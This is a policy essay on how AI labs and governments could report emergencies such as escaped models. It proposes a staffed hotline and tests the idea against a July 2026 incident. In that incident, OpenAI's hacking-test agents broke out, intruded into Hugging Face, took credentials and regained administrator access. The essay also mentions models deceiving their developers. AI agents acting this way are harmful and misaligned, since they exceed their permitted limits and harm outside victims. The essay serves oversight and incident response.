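The US government began setting up arrangements with AI labs several weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Members of Congress, outside researchers and foreign officials added their own plans in the second half of the year. The table shows how far the main efforts had progressed by early December, and how each would help the engineer who finds at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that a model has attacked another firm.

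| Arrangement | Status | What it would change at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Ordered on 2 June, due by 2 July | Takes routine flaw reports off the emergency line |
| NSA tests of models' hacking ability | Ordered on 2 June, due by 1 August | NSA staff may already know the model |
| Voluntary framework for early access to models | Ordered on 2 June, due by 1 August | The order gives it no emergency role |
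| Confidential safety measures | Reported in August | Unknown |
| Practices for control incidents | Published in October, voluntary | Advise the lab to notify the government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October | No emergency role announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced on 23 July | A report due in 72 hours, and a power to stop a model |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Proposed on 15 July | Classified warnings in both directions |
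| Crisis hotlines with China | Head of MI6 called for them on 5 December | Governments could explain an attack to each other |

### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives.

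The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep different groups' scans from interfering with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs come first. If it works, it should reduce software maintainers' backlog and keep ordinary flaws away from the people who answer emergency calls.

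The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that nobody has set criteria for who can be a trusted partner.

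The NSA's tests could help in an emergency, because a specialist who has spent weeks with a model will understand a call about it much faster than a watch officer used to ransomware. But the tests cover only hacking, so they would reveal little about a model's ability to design pathogens. The access period also comes just before release, and a model can escape months earlier, during the lab's own tests.

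The order gives labs little guidance on whom to call. It makes the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) jointly responsible for the framework, and requires consultation with the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST. It does not name the FBI or CAISI. It specifies no telephone number, duty officer or time limit for reporting an incident. Its deadlines, all in days, bind only the agencies.

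One section of the order may discourage labs from calling. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to check that nobody can use their agents for unauthorised access. Laws aimed at hackers are a poor fit for an escape that nobody intended, but a cautious lawyer would notice that the order doesn't promise leniency to a lab that reports its own model.

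### What followed the order

Ten days later, the government intervened at a lab without using any of this. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), the government forced Anthropic on 12 June to take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work in general. It restored access on 30 June, 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government.

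Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and now works at the research centre GovAI, compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which two sides without shared facts made up the rules as they went. Hersman has a reason to stress the improvisation, since the essay argues for a new institution. With an escalation channel, Anthropic's engineers and the government's specialists could have joined one call that first night to try to reproduce the jailbreak, though the channel would not have settled whether it was serious enough to justify the takedown.

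Trump had also signed a national security memorandum on 5 June. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Hersman says it gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships for sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, vetting staff and securing data centres. If the period ran from the signing, it ended on 3 October.

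The public has seen little of the results. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA did not say whether it had asked American AI firms to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. Reports earlier that week had claimed that it had. If the agency did ask, the labs had to decide whether the request was genuine, because an impostor working for a foreign government might well make the same request. Both sides should also have a signed and timestamped record of who asked for what, even if it stays secret for years.

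The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. On 30 July Anthropic said a review of its own tests had found three more cases in which models reached the open internet and interacted with outside systems, according to War on the Rocks. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed, so a warning could come only from the lab or from an agency the lab had told.

Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House and AI companies were working on safety measures in secret, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published list of after-hours phone numbers would attract hoaxers. But the government could disclose, without helping an impostor, whether a line exists, what hours it covers and how quickly people answered the last test. The UN published test results for its directory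 of cyber contacts even though they were embarrassing.

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October are the most concrete result that outsiders can read. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The ninth practice is to notify the government. An NSA press release gives examples of incidents: agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or exploit flaws to gain access. An engineer can recognise these types of incident in the first hour, when they can still only guess at the severity.

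In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The report, announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), leaves information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users for future work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story. The task force will also reach out to groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The other members named in the story are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology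 officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of these jobs involves running a watch desk, and the announcement did not mention one. A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would in effect police themselves.

The task force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so it might get a quick decision on a warning. But impostors have posed as Wiles, so a lab would need a way to verify a nighttime call from the task force.

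In November the White House also made Clayton acting national cyber director while its nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*). The June order gives the cyber director a consulting role in the clearinghouse, the model tests and the framework. Having Clayton oversee the intelligence agencies and the AI task force while also serving as cyber director should make coordination easier, but it leaves the government one fewer senior official to call if he is unavailable.

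Clayton could also make a useful change without Congress, because his office issued the rules for CRITIC messages, the urgent warnings to the president that only intelligence officials may write. He could revise the rules to let designated staff at CISA and CAISI write one about an AI emergency, and add escaped models to the examples.

Stanciuc's report also described a hack of an unclassified system that the CIA, Clayton's office and at least one other spy agency used to study public and commercial information. The New York Times' sources said classified material was not at risk. Some of them believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released this year. The FBI has warned that Artex can break into a network in under three hours.

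No one has said that the hacked system handled incident reports. But hackers who can get into an agency's unclassified networks could read a lab's emailed report about an unfixed flaw before the duty officer does, so the agency needs an out-of-band route as much as the lab does.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier discussion draft. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its revenue.

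The bill would require labs to report stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer, even if nobody is hurt. Deception that a test is designed to provoke would be exempt. The bill would close a large gap in California's law, which requires a report of stolen weights only after somebody has died or been injured. In the 3 a.m. example, the lab's report would be due by 03:00 on Wednesday.

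The bill would do much less to help on the first night of an incident. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have no duty to pass them on and no power to demand documents. The bill provides no money, although staffing a two-seat desk around the clock takes about 11 people. A report would have to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It would not have to give the time the company found out, though future regulations could require that.

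Members of the public could also send in reports, so an employee who disagreed with a lab's silence could report the matter themselves. But the sponsors left out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee who did this might lose their job.

The larger change would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on catastrophic-risk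 grounds. A narrow jailbreak of the kind Anthropic described in June would probably not meet the standard for an order.

The bill sensibly covers internal use, because several of the models that escaped in 2026 were running in their developers' own tests. The power to order a lab to stop its model matters when the lab refuses, but in most emergencies the lab will want to stop the model and can do so without an order. An order cannot stop a stolen copy on someone else's computers. The government would most need help from the NSA and the FBI in that case, and the bill does not say how Commerce should work with them or with CISA.

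The Secretary might also hear of a danger too late. The bill requires referrals to the Secretary only from the outside verification organisations that the very largest developers, about five companies, would have to hire. These organisations would have 72 hours to make a referral. If one learned of a danger only from a lab's report, and both the lab and the organisation took all the time allowed, the Secretary would hear on the sixth day.

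The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, including California's, according to its sponsors. California's requirement to report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours could disappear, which would be a poor trade unless Congress added an equivalent.

### A fusion centre for classified warnings

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where labs and intelligence agencies would share information through a two-way classified channel. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to build biological weapons but cannot see what those groups ask a chatbot, while labs see the prompts but don't know which users are dangerous. Companies would report suspicious users and dangerous capabilities, and the government would share intelligence that helps them spot the next attempt. The centre would also test models against real threat information, run exercises, and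 send warnings in a crisis.

Hersman's proposal, published on 15 July, would start with biological risks, on the grounds that arrangements for sharing cyber threats are better developed. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in the next day, and two companies took four more days to discover that they were investigating the same attack. The cyber arrangements may therefore need more help than Hersman assumes.

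Classification makes a round-the-clock desk harder to staff. Hersman expects security clearances to stay slow and to go to few company staff, all of them US citizens. Keeping one cleared person on duty at all times at each of six labs would take about 32 people, or 5.25 per post. The proposal has two ways to manage with fewer cleared people. An agency can tell an uncleared person one specific secret after a single briefing. It can also write warnings with a "tear line", below which the text is less secret and can be passed on. A tear line would suit a night call better. If the FBI learned that a foreign service had copied a lab's weights, it could use the text below the line to tell the lab which server to check, without revealing how it knew.

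Hersman's proposal would bar the government from using shared information to punish companies, and would shield companies from liability if they act in good faith. These protections would address the worry a lawyer at OpenAI might have had in July about calling the FBI. Company staff and government officials would govern the centre together, which should make labs more willing to use it.

But separating the centre from law enforcement can hurt investigations and victims. Suppose the FBI is looking for an unknown hacker, and a lab has told the centre that its model did it. If the rules keep the centre from telling the FBI, the bureau wastes days and the victim doesn't learn what to clean up. The centre would need a standing exception to tell victims and the investigators helping them.

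The proposal also only loosely covers escaped models. Hersman's list of what companies would share includes suspicious behaviour by users, risky prompts and outputs, capability findings, and evidence of foreign targeting. All but the capability findings involve a person misusing the model. A lab whose model had acted on its own might reasonably conclude that it should report the incident elsewhere.

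Export controls are another obstacle because they restrict sharing information that could help someone build weapons. Hersman warns that a lab might risk criminal penalties by passing on a controlled finding, so staying silent would be safer for the lab. If a model gave someone working instructions for making a pathogen, for example, a lawyer might delay the report. The first call could leave out the instructions and tell the duty officer only that they exist and who has them.

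### Other countries and hotlines between states

Other governments mix compulsory and voluntary arrangements differently. The EU has binding rules and reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days for companies that sign its code of practice. Levi and colleagues describe Britain's AI Security Institute as more established in government testing than anything in the June order, although labs still take part voluntarily.

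China requires AI providers to report unlawful content and misuse, but does not set fixed deadlines as the American state laws do. Some Chinese institutions and companies now support broader reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August. Contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as Western researchers. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps.

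Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate incident reporting so that one platform's findings help protect others. They define an AI incident as an event that causes harm, such as injury, property loss or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that escaped but did no damage would count at most as a near miss, although the lab would have the same few hours to catch it before it caused harm.

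In a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, proposed something closer to the 1963 hotline. She said that Britain and China "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting", even if they disagree about much else (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Lin reports no Chinese reply.

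A hotline between states would do a different job from a lab's escalation channel. If a British lab's model attacked a Chinese hospital, London could use the hotline to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack and that the lab was stopping it, much as President Johnson explained the movements of US carrier planes to Moscow in 1967. But London would first have to hear from the lab. Without a good domestic channel, British officials would mostly be telling Beijing that they were still finding out what had happened.

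China's record on military calls is discouraging, since its officials have left some unanswered and declined others. The two sides might do better to start with routine messages, like those that kept the nuclear risk reduction centers in practice. They could, for example, notify each other of large tests of hacking agents. They would also learn whether the desk at the other end could do more than answer.

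Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what such a call could achieve. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than three billion times in six months. If one of them attacked a British bank, the Chinese government could truthfully say that it did not know who was running it, and neither it nor Alibaba could switch it off. As Metreweli said, "Released models cannot be recalled." After the hack of the American spy agencies, some early signs pointed to China, partly because a Chinese engineer had released the tool, but investigators did not know who was responsible. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and the Americans would have had no good way to tell whether a denial made on a hotline was true.

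## A specification for a channel, tried on July 2026, and the objections to it

The specification below is new, and no government or lab has adopted it. It combines arrangements from nuclear regulation, diplomacy, finance and computer security, and its numbers are judgments that a real agency would revise after a few months. It assumes one government desk and six American labs. CISA hosts the desk because it already has staff working at night, and CAISI supplies specialists who know the models.

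### The specification

| Part | Requirement | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Two duty officers at every hour, AI specialists on call, and a named official who can approve action | The nuclear regulator's operations centre |
| Lab staff | One duty officer at every hour who can stop a test, with two senior contacts as backup | Nuclear plants and brokers |
| Identity check | A callback to the number on file, then a word from a printed code sheet | Aircraft warnings to nuclear plants |
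| First message | Seven fixed fields and no analysis of causes | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| Receipt | Both sides sign the time, and whoever must act repeats the main points | Failures on September 11 |
| Log | Copies with the lab, the agency and an independent custodian | Public logs of website certificates |
| Tests | One unannounced call a month in each direction, with published answer times | The Washington–Moscow line and the UN directory |

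Staffing the agency's two seats takes 11 or 12 people, and staffing each lab's seat takes about six. Victims such as Hugging Face would not belong to the scheme, so when the FBI or CISA received a victim's report that mentioned an AI agent, it would pass the report to the desk within an hour.

The type of event decides whom the desk wakes.

| Level | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A model or an intruder is active in another organisation's systems; someone has copied a model's weights; a model has given somebody practical help with a weapon of mass destruction | The lab phones. The officer wakes a specialist, the FBI and NSA duty officers and the named official, and warns any victim |
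| Same day | A model has broken its limits inside the lab's own network, or the lab cannot explain within 30 minutes what a model is doing | The lab sends the seven fields in writing. The officer compares them with other reports at once |
| Weekly | A model tried to break its limits and failed | The lab lists the attempt on a form |

The urgent list follows Gomez and colleagues, who borrow from the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. They would escalate before anyone confirms harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. All three conditions hold for stolen weights.

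Within an hour of an urgent call, the lab sends searchable traces of the attack. Within six hours it sends a written update that separates what staff saw from what they infer and lists the evidence they lack. By the end of the first day an outside evaluator gets access to the lab's evidence, since a company under commercial pressure shouldn't be the only judge of its own incident. The evaluator gives a diagnosis to officials, who decide what risks to accept.

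Monthly tests are a weak check on any single lab. A lab that misses one call in ten still has a 28% chance of answering all 12 in a year. But the desk would make 72 calls a year to the six labs, and if the labs missed one in ten overall, the chance of their answering every call would be about one in 2,000. Only 40 of a week's 168 hours are office hours, so about nine of each lab's 12 tests should fall at night or on a weekend.

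### July 2026 with the channel in place

A line from OpenAI to the government would not have protected Hugging Face. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July.

Under these levels, OpenAI would have written to the desk on 5 July, after finding that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server. The officer would have learned that the server was offline and that OpenAI was about to report the flaw to the software's maker. Nobody outside the company could have done much with that information. The agents got out again on 8 July through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the maker knew about. A specialist with better judgment than OpenAI's own staff might have asked whether the tests should restart so soon, but a telephone line can't guarantee that such a specialist will be on it.

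A message on 19 July could have saved a little time, somewhere between 6 and 30 hours. That assumes OpenAI had written at 17:37 UTC, when it began stopping the tests, and the officer had noticed the resemblance to Hugging Face's report. The range is wide because the two companies made the connection on 20 July at an hour neither has published. The extra time would mostly have helped the owners of other accounts that the agents had used, whom OpenAI had to find and tell one by one.

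A line from government to labs could have helped more. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. The table compares what the desk could have relayed to all six labs that day with OpenAI's message of 19 July.

| Field | Relayed from Hugging Face, 16 July | From OpenAI, 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Caller, and number to ring back | The desk, naming Hugging Face with its consent | OpenAI's duty officer |
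| What people have seen | An autonomous agent system broke into production servers and took credentials | Agents in a hacking test took control of internal systems |
| Is it still happening? | No | Yes |
| Whose systems? | Hugging Face's | OpenAI's, and perhaps others |
| What nobody understands | Which model it was and who ran it | How the agents got in and whether they went further |
| Times | When Hugging Face noticed and when it reported | Alert at 12:03, message at 17:37 |
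| Request | Search all outgoing traffic, including tests, for these accounts and addresses | Compare this with recent break-ins |

Hugging Face published most of the information in the middle column on 16 July, but it could not safely publish the accounts and addresses in the last row. Its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the 17,613 logged actions, notes that the company removed or disguised the hostnames and indicators. A lab reading either would have had little to search for. A private channel is useful here because it can carry details that would help attackers or expose other victims if published.

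If the desk had relayed the traces by the end of 16 July and OpenAI had taken a day to search, OpenAI would have had its answer 36 hours before its own alert and almost 39 hours before its agents read 956 stored secrets in its cloud systems. OpenAI reports that one group of agents regained administrator access on 19 July using key material that earlier agents had left in a cache. Stopping the tests on 18 July would have prevented that, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already removed the intruders.

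### What the better outcome depends on

Hugging Face would have had to give the FBI the traces as well as reporting the attack. The FBI would have had to pass the traces on, even though it was investigating a crime and the culprit might have worked for one of the labs. Before sending any details, the desk could ask every lab to stop deleting logs, which would reduce the risk of losing evidence.

The wording of the request would have mattered too. On 16 July Hugging Face thought the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. A desk that shared this assumption would have asked each lab whether a customer was responsible. OpenAI would then have searched its customers' traffic and found nothing, because the agents were running in its own research environment.

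If five such steps each had a 70% chance of success, the whole chain would work 17% of the time. At 90% each, it would work 59% of the time. These odds are invented, but they suggest the desk should rehearse the whole chain from victim to lab, not just the telephone call.

Several facts that would settle the matter are not public. The most important is when Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If it had the name by 16 July, the desk could have made one call instead of six. Officials also have not said what they did with the report.

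The incident also supports the specification's out-of-band route, which victims need as much as labs do. By 12 July the agents held every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, and a key to its private network, so they might have read any plans that staff discussed over company chat.

Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI's programme for trusted security teams could have helped in the first hours, but OpenAI gave Hugging Face access only once the two companies were working together. A lab's duty officer should be able to grant such access to a verified victim the same night.

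### What a paper exercise shows

The levels above have never been used in a live incident. The closest evidence comes from a walkthrough by Gomez and colleagues, modelled on security teams' tabletop exercises. For each of ten AI incidents, they asked whether their criteria would have raised the alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time.

Five of the ten incidents met the criteria for escalation, two reached only a lower "alert" level and three were discarded. The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. But an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy reached only the alert level, and an alleged plot to make the poison ricin was discarded. The criteria are for deciding whether other countries need to coordinate, which is a higher threshold than waking a duty officer requires, so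 a national desk should flag more incidents.

They also found harms that an emergency line can't handle. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in conversations with ChatGPT. An alarm triggered by the existence of such a problem would ring constantly and soon become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering the alarm when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A lab could report the rate weekly and phone only after a sudden jump.

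This was a desk exercise on a small sample, run by the team that wrote the criteria. Nobody had to find a telephone number, wake a colleague or persuade a lawyer, the steps that failed at Three Mile Island and Intercontinental Exchange. An exercise for this channel should start with an unannounced call at night, give the officer incomplete facts, and run for 72 hours with real shift changes.

### Fear of lawsuits and publicity

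A lab that reports its own model gives evidence to people who might sue or prosecute it. The main American law protecting those who share cyber threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the law firm Hunton, the act has safeguards against liability and disclosure, protects legal privilege, and limits how regulators can use what companies share. Companies get this protection only if they follow the act's strict privacy limits, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025).

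The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The first extension ran to 30 January 2026. President Trump signed another on 3 February that ran to 30 September, and a stopgap then extended the law to 11 December. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on 8 December that a House spending bill would extend it to 19 March. The Trump administration wants a long renewal, but Senator Rand Paul has opposed one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for protection through 2035.

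A lapse does not forbid sharing, and information that companies shared earlier stays protected. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. Cybersecurity Dive noted after the 2025 lapse that firms that had stopped sharing might not restart with another expiry date so close. A lab's night staff should be able to phone without checking whether the law has lapsed.

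The law's narrow scope is a larger problem than its need for renewal. It protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but it would not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the break-in. It also covers only cyber threats, so it would not protect a report that a model had explained how to make a pathogen.

The agency could fix part of this by stating in its agreement with each lab that a call is neither an admission nor a formal notice, and that the agency will not penalise an honest mistake. That would not bind victims, other agencies or state attorneys general, so Congress would have to bar anyone from using the call itself as evidence of fault. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, which plaintiffs generally can't cite to prove that a company was negligent. Victims could still prove their case from logs and other records. Complete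 immunity would be unfair, because it would leave a company like Hugging Face to pay for somebody else's test.

Fear of publicity is a weaker reason for a lab to stay silent than it seems, because the news can come out anyway. In July the victim published first, and journalists found people willing to talk within a week. A lab that called promptly and has a receipt can at least show that it acted.

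### Users' data and secret contacts with intelligence agencies

A private line between labs and the NSA could become a way to watch users without a warrant, and it could let officials pressure a company with no public record of the request. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a civil liberties institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The same reasoning applies to a private line.

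Putting the desk in a civilian agency answers part of the objection. The specification's seven fields cover what a model did and to whom, and none is for a user's name or conversations. When a person is behind the danger, the lab should use the existing procedures for emergency disclosure to the police, which have their own rules. Officials could use the line to send warnings and to ask labs to search their own systems, but not to request customer records. An inspector general could use the custodian's copy of the log to check compliance every year and publish how many calls had included personal data.

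These limits should be in the agreements as well as in statute. Matishak notes that Section 702, a major American surveillance power, expired earlier in 2026, yet the eavesdropping programme continues under a court certification that lasts until March. By contrast, the legal protections for companies that share threat information stop covering new exchanges as soon as the law behind them lapses. Users have some reason to distrust the arrangement, and a later audit will not fully reassure those who do.

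### False alarms and a single desk

Too many calls would wear the staff out. If an officer contacted a specialist about each of the two calls a day in the earlier planning estimate, about 11 a week would come outside office hours. If officers passed on only urgent calls, and one call in five met the urgent test, the figure would be about two.

Most of the remaining reports come as written messages. If labs reported a thousand minor escapes in three months and each report took ten minutes to read, reading them would take the desk just under two hours a day. The officer should compare the reports by cause as well as by severity, so that repeated escapes from one faulty test environment stand out. The desk should publish how many urgent calls proved unnecessary and revise the list of events every few months.

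A single desk can also fail completely, through a power cut, a cyberattack or a dispute over the agency's budget. A lab would then be worse off than if it had kept its own contacts. But staffing two seats at each of four agencies would take 44 to 48 people, and the lab would again have to guess which agency to call. A second number, answered at a different site on different equipment, would be cheaper. The FBI's round-the-clock command centre could answer it if its staff held copies of the code sheets. A separate site let Washington reach Moscow on September 11. Some of the monthly tests should simulate an outage at the main desk.

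The desk would also be a good target for spies, since it would know about every lab's unfixed weaknesses. Separate code sheets for each lab limit what one theft reveals, and the desk should delete technical details from its systems once a flaw is fixed, leaving the encrypted copy with the custodian. A government under attack may also need the line. In September, OpenAI said that its models may have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). In such a case, the agency's staff might see the first signs, and they should call the lab.

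### Secrecy that hides failure

A confidential channel could protect a slow lab or agency from embarrassment. The July incident shows how long outsiders can wait for information even without one. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to publish more of its account "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's report came out on 26 August and still did not give a time for any notice to a government. A coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation that would examine, among other things, whether reporting mechanisms were adequate (MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

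Within 30 days of an urgent call, the agency would publish the lab's name and the times of detection, awareness, notification, acknowledgement and action, but the contents of the call could stay secret. For a call on 19 July, the deadline would have been 18 August, eight days before OpenAI's report. Leaving out the name would not hide the lab's identity, because there are only six labs. Either side could ask for more time to protect an investigation or keep an unfixed flaw secret, but an inspector general would decide, because the lab and the agency might both prefer not to publish.

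Receipts would show the hour in universal time, which would also settle small disputes, such as whether OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 or 17 July.

Published call times won't reveal incidents that nobody called about, so the inspector general should compare the log with victims' reports to the FBI and ask any lab that appears in those reports but not in the log why it never called.

### Whether a regulator should answer

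A company speaks differently to an adviser than to an official who can fine it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is an adviser, and it doesn't share victims' details with regulators unless the victims consent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, answers emergency calls itself. That works because the law requires plants to call, and because the commission's inspectors know the plants well enough to notice when one fails to report an emergency.

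AI labs have no such regulator yet, so the desk should not have the power to punish. It would not share the contents of calls with whichever office enforces the reporting laws, and the lab would file its formal report with that office separately. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, for example, that office would be in the Commerce Department, separate from a desk at CISA.

The drawback of this separation is that a lab could tell the desk everything and the regulator almost nothing. The signed receipt helps with this. A lab accused of reporting late can show the regulator when it called, and if it refuses to produce a receipt, the regulator has reason to ask whether it called on time. The regulator could also see from the desk's published times that a call took place, then use its own powers to demand the facts from the lab.
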